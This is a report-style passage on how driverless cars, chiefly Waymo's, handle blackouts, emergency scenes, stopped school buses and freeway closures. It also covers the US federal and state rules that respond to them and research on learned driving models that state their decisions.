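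The change removes the human check and leaves the car to follow the fixed rule on its own. This should work well at an ordinary crossroads. At a wide junction where human drivers are ignoring the four-way stop, the car has to judge the danger alone, and any mistake in the software will be the same in every car. An earthquake might also stop the message from reaching the cars by damaging the phone network along with the power supply.

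Koopman called the stoppages an "operational management failure" and thought the cars' software had probably not failed. He believed Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having problems. He was more worried about an earthquake, when stalled robotaxis could block roads that rescuers need. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), he argues that regulators should require proof that companies can handle an earthquake. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that he also wants Waymo to hold disaster drills with city officials. Drills would test whether a few dozen people can manage several hundred cars at once, which cannot be tested by simulating one car.

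Smith's objection concerns the minimal risk condition, and for four years he has been urging SAE to set a minimum for what counts as one. If a car waiting for advice pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, he thinks it arguably belongs in Level 3. A Level 3 vehicle needs a person in the driver's seat ready to take over, and a robotaxi has nobody there. Smith did not know exactly what Waymo's software does while it waits, so his argument is more about the definition than about how the cars behave.

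The remedy he suggests would be useful in any case. A car that has to wait several minutes could first pull over to the kerb, if it could do so safely. The car would still lose time, but an ambulance could get past.

Outsiders have found it hard to check any of these explanations. In January 2026, a Waymo representative declined to tell California's Public Utilities Commission how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports. After a judge reprimanded the company, it later gave the number as 1,593. At the March hearing, it still would not say how long the stalled cars had blocked traffic. A Senate inquiry found that no robotaxi company would disclose how often remote staff intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). To find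 out why the queue formed, an investigator would need to know when each request was made and answered, and how many staff were on duty.

### What crews at a fire or crash need to know

During the blackout, emergency crews could see that the cars had stopped but couldn't tell how long they would stay there. The city's emergency management department called Waymo's hotline for first responders (police, fire and ambulance crews) 31 times, and one staff member spent 53 minutes on hold. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the department, said her colleagues had become "a default roadside assistance" for the cars.

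A moving car is more dangerous to a crew than a stopped one. Firefighters laying a hose across a street can usually tell from an approaching driver's face, or from the car slowing down, that the driver has seen them. A driverless car may give no such sign. At the March hearing, a deputy fire chief described a Waymo that came so close to his crew's scene that a firefighter had to leave to deal with it.

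On 8 July 2026 Jonathan Morrison, the head of the federal safety agency NHTSA, wrote to every developer of driverless cars. NHTSA (2026) reported "a clear pattern" of interference with first responders over several months. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes and blocked ambulances and firefighters. Some had failed to recognise flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones. NHTSA called this a "functional insufficiency", an engineering term for when a system works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation.

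NHTSA also rejected the excuse that emergency scenes are rare or extreme "edge cases". The size of the fleets supports NHTSA's position, as it did in Cruise's case. Suppose someone who drives 10,000 miles a year passes one emergency scene in that time. At that rate, Waymo's cars, which drive more than four million miles a week, would pass about 400 every week. The letter gives no number of incidents, so readers can't use it to work out how often the cars get such scenes wrong or whether one company does worse than another.

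Fischer (2026), in *Green Lights and Red Flags*, notes that the letter is a call to action, not a binding rule. It names no company and sets no performance standard. NHTSA asked developers to bring their solutions to meetings it would schedule by the end of July, and warned that it would use its enforcement powers against those that did not deal with significant safety concerns. NHTSA was already drafting its first major guidance for developers since 2017, and at the end of July it announced a public docket (an official file for documents and comments) to go with the guidance. The subjects include emergency crews and remote assistance.

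### Federal tests for emergency scenes

Binding federal requirements will take longer. In March 2026 NHTSA started work on performance requirements for automated driving systems. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) explains that under American law both the requirements and their tests must be practicable and objective. In Transport Topics' *NHTSA takes aim at autonomous car mishaps in rulemaking push*, Morrison says the agency wants to identify and measure "behavioral competencies" so that a manufacturer can know "with certainty" whether its vehicle complies. He hopes to finish before the end of President Trump's term.

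In Kaplow's terms, Morrison wants a rule. A test might place three cones, a flare and a parked fire engine on a track and require the car to stop at least 20 metres away. Manufacturers would know exactly what their cars had to do, and a car that drove through the cones would clearly fail.

But crews set up every scene differently. A car tuned to the cones and flare on the test track might still drive over a hose or past an officer waving a torch. NHTSA could vary the layout from test to test, but it would then need an objective way to decide which layouts are equally difficult. The United Nations regulation deals with unforeseen scenes through the manufacturer's safety case, which authorities must use more judgement to assess. The United States voted for that regulation in June, but its own requirements must still meet the stricter demand for objectivity.

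In Congress, a bill by Kevin Mullin of California would give NHTSA two years to set minimum standards for how driverless cars support emergency crews. According to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026), the bill is unlikely to progress in the current Congress, though lawmakers could include it in a later transport bill.

### California's thirty seconds

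Since 1 July 2026, a California law has given emergency crews more direct control over cars that operate without a human driver. The law, which FindLaw reproduces, requires manufacturers to run a dedicated phone line for emergency officials and answer it within 30 seconds. Each car must also have a two-way voice link that lets someone standing beside it reach a remote operator just as quickly.

That operator must be able to immobilise the car, let an official move it, or move it as the official directs. If the car has an override that lets someone at the scene move it, police and firefighters must have access to the override and be trained to use it. These powers matter more than how quickly the operator answers, since one who answered at once but could not move the car would be of little use to an ambulance driver.

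Officials can also send an emergency geofencing message, which identifies an area that driverless cars must leave or avoid. The manufacturer then has two minutes to pass the message to its fleet. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says that the state may restrict or suspend a company's permit if its cars do not leave or avoid the area. Police can now send a manufacturer a formal notice when one of its cars commits a moving violation.

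This gives a fire crew useful predictability. Without having to know how the software interprets smoke, the crew knows that someone will answer and can hold the car still or move it. Like the aviation rules adopted after Überlingen, the law establishes whose instruction prevails, but it gives authority to the people at the scene.

Clearing an area works better for a single burning building than for a blackout, because a car that hasn't reached the fire can take another street, while a car already waiting at a dark junction would have to cross it, and perhaps several more, to leave. The law also sets a deadline for the company to instruct its cars, but none for the cars to leave.

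California's governor signed a law on 30 September 2026 that goes further and takes effect in July 2028. According to Legal 500, manufacturers will have to send local technicians to move or tow immobilised cars, and tell cities where their cars are during a fleetwide failure. Cities will be able to seek up to $10,000 for each vehicle that blocks emergency crews for more than 30 minutes.

The new law also requires enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions that might run at once. How much this requirement helps in a blackout will depend on how regulators interpret it. In the earlier calculation, 20 staff can handle at most 20 sessions at once, so a company could meet a narrow reading of the requirement by providing capacity for only 20, while 380 cars waited for an answer.

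### Texas and its response plans

Texas relies more on advance paperwork. Companies that operate driverless vehicles commercially have needed state authorisation since 28 May 2026 (TxDMV, *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements*, 2026). They must certify that each vehicle can obey traffic law, carries a recording device and can reach a minimal risk condition if the system fails (TxDMV, *Automated Vehicle Application System*, 2026). They must also file a plan for how emergency crews should interact with the vehicle.

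A written plan lets a fire department learn in advance how to approach a car, disable it and contact the company. But Texas DPS's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists 18 plans from 16 companies, so a crew has to recognise the vehicle and recall the right plan. Jalopnik's *Tesla Cybercab's Touchscreen Is Already Proving To Be A Problem* reports that Tesla's documents for its new robotaxi run to more than 70 pages. Crews can move the car themselves only through its touchscreen. An Austin fire captain worried that the touchscreen might not work if it cracked or lost power, or if a firefighter was wearing gloves.

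The Texas certificates might not have prevented what happened in San Francisco. It could have happened without a system failure in any of Waymo's cars, and a car stopped in a traffic lane may count as having reached a minimal risk condition under the present definition.

The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) also has limited power to respond afterwards. It may act against a company only if a vehicle is operating in a way that could cause serious bodily injury, according to its *Senate Bill 2807 (89R) Law Enforcement Information Sheet* (2026). Blocking an ambulance might qualify, because the definition of serious bodily injury includes a substantial risk of death, but several hundred cars that only stopped traffic probably would not. Police can still enforce ordinary traffic law.

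### Fewer crashes, and still in the way

Two weeks after NHTSA's letter, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, published a favourable study of the same cars. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years.

Robotaxi crash reports were hard to compare fairly with those of human drivers. Until 2025, robotaxi companies had to report very minor incidents to NHTSA, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a car park, whereas human drivers don't report about half of all crashes. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains how the researchers dealt with this. They took companies' reports from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates, crashes off public roads and crashes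 in which the automation was not engaged. They then read descriptions of the remaining 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They counted an airbag going off as reportable, for example, but not a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene.

Only 22% of the crashes passed this test. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of them, over about 50 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive.

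The result depends on how the researchers read each description, but only very large errors would overturn it. At the human rate, 50 million miles would have produced about 200 crashes, so the researchers would have to have wrongly excluded nearly 140. Their method may even have favoured human drivers, because the human figures leave out reportable crashes that nobody reported. Waymo's advantage varied between cities. Its crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The results cover only Waymo because no other company publishes its driverless mileage.

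Waymo's cars were rear-ended 40% less often than human-driven cars, whereas Goodall's 2021 study found that automated vehicles were rear-ended far more often. Waymo's cars may have become easier for drivers behind them to anticipate, but the two studies covered different vehicles and neither separates emergency braking from ordinary stops.

The lower crash rate is compatible with NHTSA's complaint because a car can obstruct an emergency without crashing. A car that blocks an ambulance for 40 minutes adds nothing to a count of crashes, even if the patient dies. If the study had covered December 2025, the 1,593 stoppages would have changed its result only if somebody had driven into one of the stopped cars. An average over 50 million miles also doesn't show whether failures are spread out or happen all at once. A few stalled cars a day across a city are much easier to bear than several hundred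 on the evening when its fire crews are busiest.

The same caution may contribute to both outcomes, because a car that stops whenever it is unsure will probably hit fewer people but block more streets. When Waymo made its cars more decisive at dark signals, it reduced the blocking but may have slightly increased the risk of hitting someone. According to an article in Streetsblog USA, federal standards should therefore test not only how well a car drives, but also what it does when ordinary rules stop working and whether authorised people can intervene.

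Regulators will also need to count obstructions as carefully as crashes. California now requires companies to report when their cars become immobilised, and from July 2028 the state will publish quarterly figures for each manufacturer. Researchers could then check whether a software update that reduced stalls also changed the crash rate.

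## Waymo's cars, school buses and closed freeways

A stopped school bus looks much the same anywhere in the United States, whereas fire crews and police lay out every emergency scene differently. While children get on or off, the bus flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign, and other drivers have to stop. All 50 states have such a law, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*. Drivers in Texas must also stay stopped for as long as the bus displays its signals, so they don't have to judge whether a child is about to cross. These laws leave less room for judgement than most traffic laws, but by late January 2026 school officials in Atlanta and Austin had counted more than 30 times when Waymo's cars broke them.

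### Atlanta and Austin

In September 2025 an Atlanta television station broadcast video of a Waymo driving around a stopped school bus (NPR, *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*, 2025). NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The agency thought earlier incidents were very likely because Waymo's fleet was driving two million miles a week.

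Atlanta's schools had reported six cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses by early December, the first in May and the latest on 11 November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Austin's school district had counted 19 since the start of the school year. The district's lawyer wrote that in one of them the car drove past "while the student was still in the road". Nobody was hurt in any of the incidents in either city.

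On 20 November the district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee they would obey the law. Waymo "disagreed", according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company announced a recall in early December but said its recent software fixes were sufficient and it would not suspend service.

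### Giving way to the bus

Waymo described the defect in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars usually recognised the bus and slowed down or stopped for it. But Waymo had designed them to avoid holding up priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. While a car was waiting, the software sometimes determined that the car might be in the way of the school bus or another priority vehicle. It then "reasoned that it should proceed", and the car drove on with the stop arm still out.

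This feature had existed for some time without causing the problem. In a release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, Waymo changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. The new predictions caused the software to wrongly classify waiting cars as obstructions to buses. This exposed a bad order of priorities in another part of the software.

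The fix Waymo describes corrects the software's priorities rather than its predictions. Staying still for a school bus now comes before getting out of the way or, in the terms of nuTonomy's rulebooks, the duty to stop ranks above the duty not to obstruct. This is safer than correcting the predictions, because the car should stay where it is even if the software again misjudges what the bus is about to do.

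Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on. Engineers found the cause in October, and Waymo updated the cars between 5 and 17 November. It filed the recall of 3,067 systems on 10 December, just over three weeks after the last cars were updated.

The explanation is plausible, but it can't cover every incident. Atlanta's first case was in May, three months before the release that Waymo blames. Waymo also gave a different account of the Atlanta incident that prompted the investigation, saying that the car could not see the bus's lights or stop sign, according to *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*. Changing the order of priorities would not help a car that had not detected the signals.

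### A wrong answer from remote staff

Some of the violations that Austin reported in November may have involved cars still waiting for the update, but the later ones did not. School Transportation News put the district's total at 24 by mid-January, while Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, gives 23.

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the agency's first findings on one of these cases. Just before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on an undivided street in Austin, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers then passed the bus from behind.

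The Waymo sent remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth human driver passed the bus. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the extended stop arms, followed by a fifth human driver.

The car in Austin did what the law required until an agent wrongly answered that the signals were off. The new order of priorities could not have prevented this, because once the software accepted that answer, the car had no duty to stay. The NTSB has not yet explained why the agent answered "No", what the agent could see on the screen, or how confident the software was before it sent the question. German law would have required the car to make its own safety check before acting on the answer.

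These findings are preliminary, and the NTSB has not determined a probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports that the board has since looked into another passing in Austin on 25 March.

### The recall query

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, an inquiry into whether a recall has worked. In its public summary, the agency refers to "a large number of reported incidents" of Waymo's cars passing stopped school buses. It says most of those it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the recall remedy. NHTSA will assess whether the remedy was adequate and investigate what caused the later incidents.

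NHTSA has not found that the remedy failed. The period after the remedy is much longer than the few months before it, and the fleet has grown. If the cars passed 20 buses in the 10 school weeks before the remedy and 30 in the 30 school weeks after it, 60 per cent of the incidents would have come after the remedy, even though the weekly rate had halved. NHTSA's summary includes neither the number of incidents nor the miles driven, so outsiders cannot calculate the rates. The agency marked the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post about the opening document.

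Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). That is encouraging, but this period includes the summer holidays, and a car can pass a bus without anyone issuing a citation. The first case Waymo identified, in September 2025, did not lead to a citation.

In December Waymo claimed that the update had made its cars "better than human drivers" around school buses, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). This could well be true, given that five human drivers passed the same bus on 12 January. If so, children are safer when a Waymo replaces an average driver. But NHTSA is assessing whether Waymo fixed a defect, which a car could still have even if it drives better than careless people.

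### Explaining an error and proving a correction

To explain the September failure, Waymo's engineers had to find out why particular cars had moved. They could check their explanation by replaying the recorded scenes with the new software and seeing whether the cars stayed still. To show that Waymo's cars now stop for school buses, they would also need to test scenes in which something else goes wrong.

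| Incident | What went wrong | Would the new order of priorities prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| The Atlanta case that prompted the investigation | By Waymo's account, the car could not see the signals | No |
| Cases Waymo traced to the August release | The software put clearing the way above staying still | Yes |
| Austin, 12 January 2026 | A remote agent wrongly answered that there were no active signals | No |

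The update also contained "other enhancements" to the cars' behaviour around school buses. Waymo did not describe them, but they may have helped with the first kind of failure.

A large fleet can collect evidence quickly. If cars meet n buses without a single failure, the highest failure rate p that is still plausible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, satisfies:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}\ \text{ when } n \text{ is large}$$

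Waymo says its cars encounter thousands of school buses a week. At 3,000 a week, two weeks without a failure would show that the cars fail less than once in 2,000 encounters.

Engineers could learn little about unusual encounters from that average. If one bus in a thousand is half hidden behind a lorry, the same two weeks would include only about six such buses. Stopping for all six would still be compatible with a 39% failure rate for buses hidden in this way. Engineers therefore have to seek out difficult cases, by staging them on a test track, altering recorded scenes or building benchmarks that test whether learned planners follow traffic rules. They also have to test the remote staff, since a simulator that supplies the right answer to every question would not have reproduced the January incident.

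### Thirteen cars in closed freeway lanes

Waymo had a similar problem with road closures the following spring. On 11 April 2026 one of its cars drove past a ramp closure sign into a freeway construction zone in Phoenix, and on 19 April five more did the same. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to make its cars more aware of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and in June it recalled all 3,871 of its systems that could drive on freeways without a driver.

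In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo gives the cause as "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards" and/or failing to recognise the construction zone.

A simplified planner shows how these differ. Suppose traffic has stopped ahead, and the car can either brake hard or move into a lane marked off by cones. Let p be the software's estimate of the probability that the lane is closed, C the penalty for entering a closed lane, and H the penalty for braking hard in fast traffic. The car enters the lane if:

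$$pC < H$$

The lane really is closed in each row below, and H is 80.

| | p | C | pC | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound estimate and penalty | 0.95 | 1,000 | 950 | Car brakes |
| Error of weighing | 0.95 | 50 | 47.5 | Car enters the lane |
| Error of perception | 0.05 | 1,000 | 50 | Car enters the lane |

In the second row, the software has recognised the closure, but its engineers have set the penalty too low. In the third row, the penalty is sensible, but the software has almost certainly misread the cones. A driver behind would see the same manoeuvre in both cases, but an engineer could use the logged values to tell the two errors apart.

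The errors also need different fixes. If engineers made up for poor recognition by doubling C to 2,000, the car in the third row would brake. But it would also brake hard wherever the software estimated a 5% chance of a closure, and most of those lanes would be open. Cars behind might run into it.

Waymo gives only one cause for the Phoenix entries, that the cars "did not recognize" the closure signs. For the Bay Area it gives both causes, again joined by "and/or", so readers cannot tell how many of the seven cars made each mistake. Waymo also does not identify the "other freeway hazards" that the cars were avoiding.

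### Why Waymo kept its cars off freeways

Waymo's interim remedy was to restrict freeway driving, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). A temporary ban works even when engineers don't yet know what went wrong, and it doesn't require the car to recognise a cone or a closure sign. The car needs only its map and its position to stay off a freeway, and a regulator can easily check whether it has done so.

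The ban was also far broader than the problem, because it kept the cars off all open freeways. Some of the trips presumably moved to city streets, where there are more pedestrians and cyclists. A ban may be reasonable for a few weeks, but these drawbacks make it a poor permanent solution.

Waymo had used the same approach that spring for flooded roads. While it worked on a permanent fix, it tightened the limits on driving in bad weather and updated the cars' maps, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The cars had again been able to detect a hazard without stopping for it, since on faster roads they might "slow but not stop" for a lane that could be too flooded to cross (NHTSA, 2026).

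The ban that Austin's schools asked for would have been just as easy to check, and it would have covered all three kinds of failure in the school-bus table. It would also have taken Waymo's cars off the road for more than eight hours of every school day, and some of their passengers would have travelled with human drivers, who pass school buses too. But Waymo refused on the grounds that its fixes were sufficient, and the January incidents showed that they were not. A reasonable compromise would have been a ban of a few weeks while Waymo tested the update around real buses with a safety driver on board.

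Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, a little over five weeks after the second restriction, and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. Waymo states in its amended filing with NHTSA that the new software recognises construction zones better and gives them more appropriate priority over other hazards. The software also slows the car when it detects that the car may be in a construction zone. Waymo has added measures to keep cars out of planned closures and made remote staff better able to help a car that enters one.

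These changes address both causes, but Waymo reports no test results for them. The first measures, taken after Phoenix, did not prevent the entries in the Bay Area a month later.

### What the filings leave out

Waymo left the "Description of the cause" field on NHTSA's recall form blank for both the school-bus and construction-zone recalls, but described the causes elsewhere on the form in a few sentences of ordinary language. In earlier filings on a car that hit a utility pole (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024)) and on collisions with gates and chains (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*), the field contains only "NR".

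Those sentences do not show how the software decides. When Waymo writes that the software "reasoned" that a car should proceed, it could be describing a written rule, a comparison of penalties or the output of a learned model. Waymo does not disclose whether the software treated stopping for a school bus as a strict requirement or assigned a penalty for failing to stop, how large any penalty was, or how certain the software must be that a stop arm is out. Waymo says it successfully validated the school-bus update, but not how many scenes it tested or how often the car failed.

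The school-bus filing does not mention Waymo's path-checking layer either, so outsiders cannot tell whether the recalled cars had the layer, whether it included the school-bus law, or whether it wrongly approved the cars' paths.

NHTSA can demand much more information than the form contains. It sent Waymo detailed questions in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), so its investigators may know answers that the public does not.

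### Should engineers hard-code the duty to stop?

One response to the school-bus failures is a fixed rule that a car must stop whenever its software detects a school bus with its signals on. In the cases that Waymo traced to its August release, the cars had already slowed or stopped for the bus, so this rule would have kept them from passing it, even with the faulty predictions. Bus drivers could rely on the rule, and an auditor could check it by looking for cases where the software detected the signals and the car drove past anyway.

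The constraint would not have stopped a car that failed to detect the bus's lights. On 12 January it would have helped only if the engineers had also prevented a remote agent's answer from overriding it. They would still have to choose the level of certainty required to apply the constraint. At 95%, the car will pass some buses that are loading children, and at 5%, it will stop for buses that are merely parked.

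Engineers can ease this problem by requiring less evidence for a car to stop than to start again. A car could stop for any bus that might have its signals on, and move only when its own cameras show the arm folding back or two remote agents agree that there are no signals. Asking a second agent would prevent some errors, although both agents might misread the same blurred picture, much as Mobileye's subsystems might fail together. The car would sometimes wait a minute or two behind a bus that was not loading anyone, but that delay is minor compared with the risk of hitting a child.

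A fixed rule therefore seems right for school buses, because the duty to stop has few exceptions and staying still is usually safe. The rule prevents the car from wrongly judging that it may pass a stopped bus, so engineers can concentrate on making sure it recognises when it must stop.

An absolute ban works less well for closed freeway lanes. Police sometimes direct traffic through a line of cones, a coned lane may be the only way to avoid a crash, and a car already inside a construction zone has to be able to drive out. A planner with an absolute ban on such lanes could stop in fast traffic because it had no permitted path. Slowing down when the car may be in a construction zone is more useful, because it helps even when the software is unsure. A car travels 29 metres a second at 65 mph but only 11 at 25 mph, so slowing down gives the software more time to recognise a worker and the worker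 more time to get out of the way.

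## Driving systems that learn and explain their decisions

Engineers who write a rule about closed freeway lanes are unlikely to foresee every exception. They can instead train a model on recordings of people driving, so that it learns how drivers deal with cones. It is hard to tell afterwards why such a model chose a path, so some developers now train models to output a decision, or a reason for it, in words before planning the path.

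### From camera images to a path

An end-to-end driving model is a neural network that takes in sensor data, such as camera images, and outputs a path for the car. To train it, engineers give it a recorded scene, compare its path with the one the driver took, and adjust the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the difference. They repeat this for a huge number of scenes. Unlike the weights in a cost function, the network's individual weights have no defined meaning. The model brakes because its weights produce a slower path in scenes that resemble those where drivers braked.

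*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper from the chip maker NVIDIA, describes a driving model that produces a reason before it produces a path. A vision-language model takes images from several cameras and a record of the car's recent motion, and writes a short text, for example that the car should move left because a stopped truck is blocking the right side. A second network uses the images, the motion and the text to produce a path of 64 points covering about six seconds. It starts from random numbers and refines them in ten steps into accelerations and curves that a car can follow.

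The whole process takes 99 milliseconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 m. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) points out that a correct decision can still be unsafe if it comes too late to avoid a pedestrian who suddenly crosses.

NVIDIA trained the model on scenes labelled with a decision from a fixed list, such as yielding to a pedestrian or stopping for a school bus, and with the causes of that decision. The labels could mention only what was visible before the driver acted. NVIDIA then let the model attempt scenes itself and rewarded it for giving an explanation close to the reference, producing a safe and smooth path, and matching the path to the explanation. The reward for matching is 1 if the path does what the explanation describes and 0 otherwise. NVIDIA reports that this stage of training improved the match by 37%.

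### What a checking layer can veto

Waymo's checking layer can reject a path that breaks physical limits or traffic laws. NVIDIA mentions safety cross-checks during driving as only a potential benefit of written reasons. Mobileye's formulas could also serve as a checking layer for a learned model, much as engineers can use the proofs for ACAS X to check its table.

A checking layer cannot help if the car's sensors miss the cones, and the car needs a safe alternative to any path the layer rejects.

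### The case for learned judgement

Suppose a car with a learned model comes across the lorry that has shed its footballs on a motorway. The car doesn't need a specific rule about footballs. The model may have learned from examples of other debris that drivers slow down without stopping, and its vision-language part may have learned from general text that a ball is soft. NVIDIA expects written reasoning to help most in such rare situations, because they appear in few recordings.

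A learned model has the fewest examples to draw on in rare situations. NVIDIA warns that a model trained only to imitate may memorise common patterns of reasoning and name causes that are not in the scene.

Researchers can compare a model's path with a recorded one, but the model's choices don't change the recording. A model that drifts slightly towards the kerb in every frame is barely penalised, because each new frame starts from the recorded position in the middle of the lane. In a closed-loop test, a simulator moves the car along the model's own path, so the drift adds up and other road users can react to it.

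In closed-loop simulation, NVIDIA's model left the road 35% less often than a version that produced only paths, and had 25% fewer close encounters. This supports the case for written reasons, but the 25% figure doesn't show how many close encounters there were, and the comparison comes from NVIDIA, which built both versions.

Bench2Drive is a public test of 220 short simulated routes that cover 44 kinds of difficult situation. *Commit2Drive* (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, 2026) compiles results in which end-to-end models without language completed 15% to 50% of the routes successfully, and models with language completed 30% to 67%. The models also differ in size and training data, so language may not explain the gap. Even the best model failed on a third of the routes, and developers know the 44 situations in advance, so the results are weak evidence of how the models would handle unforeseen ones.

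### Whether planners obey traffic signs

In *TrafficSignBench*, Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues (2026) tested whether planners obey traffic signs. They wrote automatic checks for 34 signs and placed the signs on road layouts from Moscow, in 29 kinds of closed-loop scenario. They designed the scenarios so that a planner that ignores the sign is likely to break the rule. For example, on some maps the shortest route to the destination uses a forbidden road, but there is also a longer legal route. Near a give-way sign, the simulator releases a line of cars onto the main road just as the test car arrives.

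Smirnova and colleagues ran 17 research planners on 5,800 test scenes. The planners included versions of each ordinary planner with hand-written sign rules, such as braking hard before a stop line. A planner succeeded if it obeyed the sign and reached its destination.

| Planner | Success without sign rules | Success with sign rules |
|---|---|---|
| CaRL, trained by trial and error | 2.9% | 80.0% |
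| PPO, trained by trial and error | 3.2% | 77.4% |
| PlanT-2, trained by imitation | 5.9% | 67.3% |
| IDM, a car-following formula | 7.2% | 76.9% |

The best ordinary planner, a variant of IDM, scored 9.0%. CaRL reached its destination in 73.7% of the scenes, so it would have looked fairly capable in a test that counted only arrivals.

Learning is not necessarily to blame for these low scores. The ordinary planners had no explicit access to the sign rules, and IDM, which is a formula, did not do meaningfully better than the learned planners. Smirnova and colleagues also retrained PlanT-2 on successful runs by the rule-following versions, this time with the signs as input. Its success rate rose from 5.9% to 72.3%. It obeyed the sign in 96.6% of the test scenes, though only about 81% of the time at pedestrian crossings and roundabouts. Most of its remaining failures were scenes where it obeyed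 the sign but never arrived.

A learned planner can therefore acquire rules from examples if someone supplies the right ones. But the retrained planner was trained and tested on the same 29 kinds of scenario, though on different maps. The results don't show what it would do at a sign that wasn't in its training, or where two rules conflict. Smirnova and colleagues also gave the planners each sign's identity directly, so the tests didn't include camera errors in reading signs.

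### Making the path follow the decision

A driverless car's stated decision helps an auditor only if the car then acts on it. Zhang and colleagues at Durham University found that an existing model, MindDrive, often failed to act on its stated decisions, and they built Commit2Drive to correct this.

Commit2Drive chooses one of four decisions: stop, slow down, keep speed or accelerate. It adds a target, such as stopping within 16 m. A fixed formula, Φ, sorts any path into the same four classes. A path that ends below 0.5 m/s counts as stopping, a change of more than 1 m/s counts as slowing or accelerating, and anything else counts as keeping speed. If d is the stated decision and a the planned path in each of N frames, the mismatch is:

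$$\text{mismatch} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\Phi(a_t) \neq d_t\right]$$

The bracket counts 1 for each frame where the two differ.

Ordinary training data allows such mismatches because each recorded scene contains only one decision and one path, so a planner can learn to reproduce the path from the images alone and ignore the decision. Zhang and colleagues therefore created retimed versions of the expert driver's route in each scene, following it at other speeds. They discarded versions that would hit someone or break a traffic rule, then trained the planner to produce a different path for each remaining decision. Without the retimed versions, the mismatch rose from 2.0% to 25.0%.

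The paper includes two example drives in which MindDrive's stated decision differed from its planned path, on 94% of frames in one and 44% in the other. Each figure comes from a single route, so neither is an average across routes.

| Frames compared | MindDrive | Commit2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| First example route | 94% | 6% |
| Second example route | 44% | 5% |
| Subset of ten routes | 80.1% | 1.8% |
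| All 219 routes analysed for MindDrive | 83.5% | not given |
| Recorded frames, open loop | 66.4% | 0.4% |

The ten-route row is the fairest comparison, and it shows a very large improvement. But part of MindDrive's mismatch may come from the definitions. One of its possible decisions is to maintain a moderate speed, which Zhang and colleagues count as keeping the current speed. A slow car that speeds up to a moderate speed therefore counts as contradicting its decision. In 63% of all MindDrive's frames, the plan accelerated after a decision to maintain speed.

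On the simpler question of whether the car should yield, Zhang and colleagues found that MindDrive's decisions and paths agreed only slightly more often than chance. The mismatch was only 19.8%, but MindDrive seldom decides to yield, so even unrelated outputs would agree most of the time. In one simulated drive, it repeatedly output a decision to maintain speed while planning to accelerate, and hit a pedestrian.

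The researchers also forced each model to adopt a different decision and recalculated the path. Commit2Drive's path followed the new decision at least 99% of the time, while MindDrive's did so 27% to 30% of the time. Commit2Drive's result is stronger evidence than a low rate of mismatch between decision and path, because it shows that the decision controls the path.

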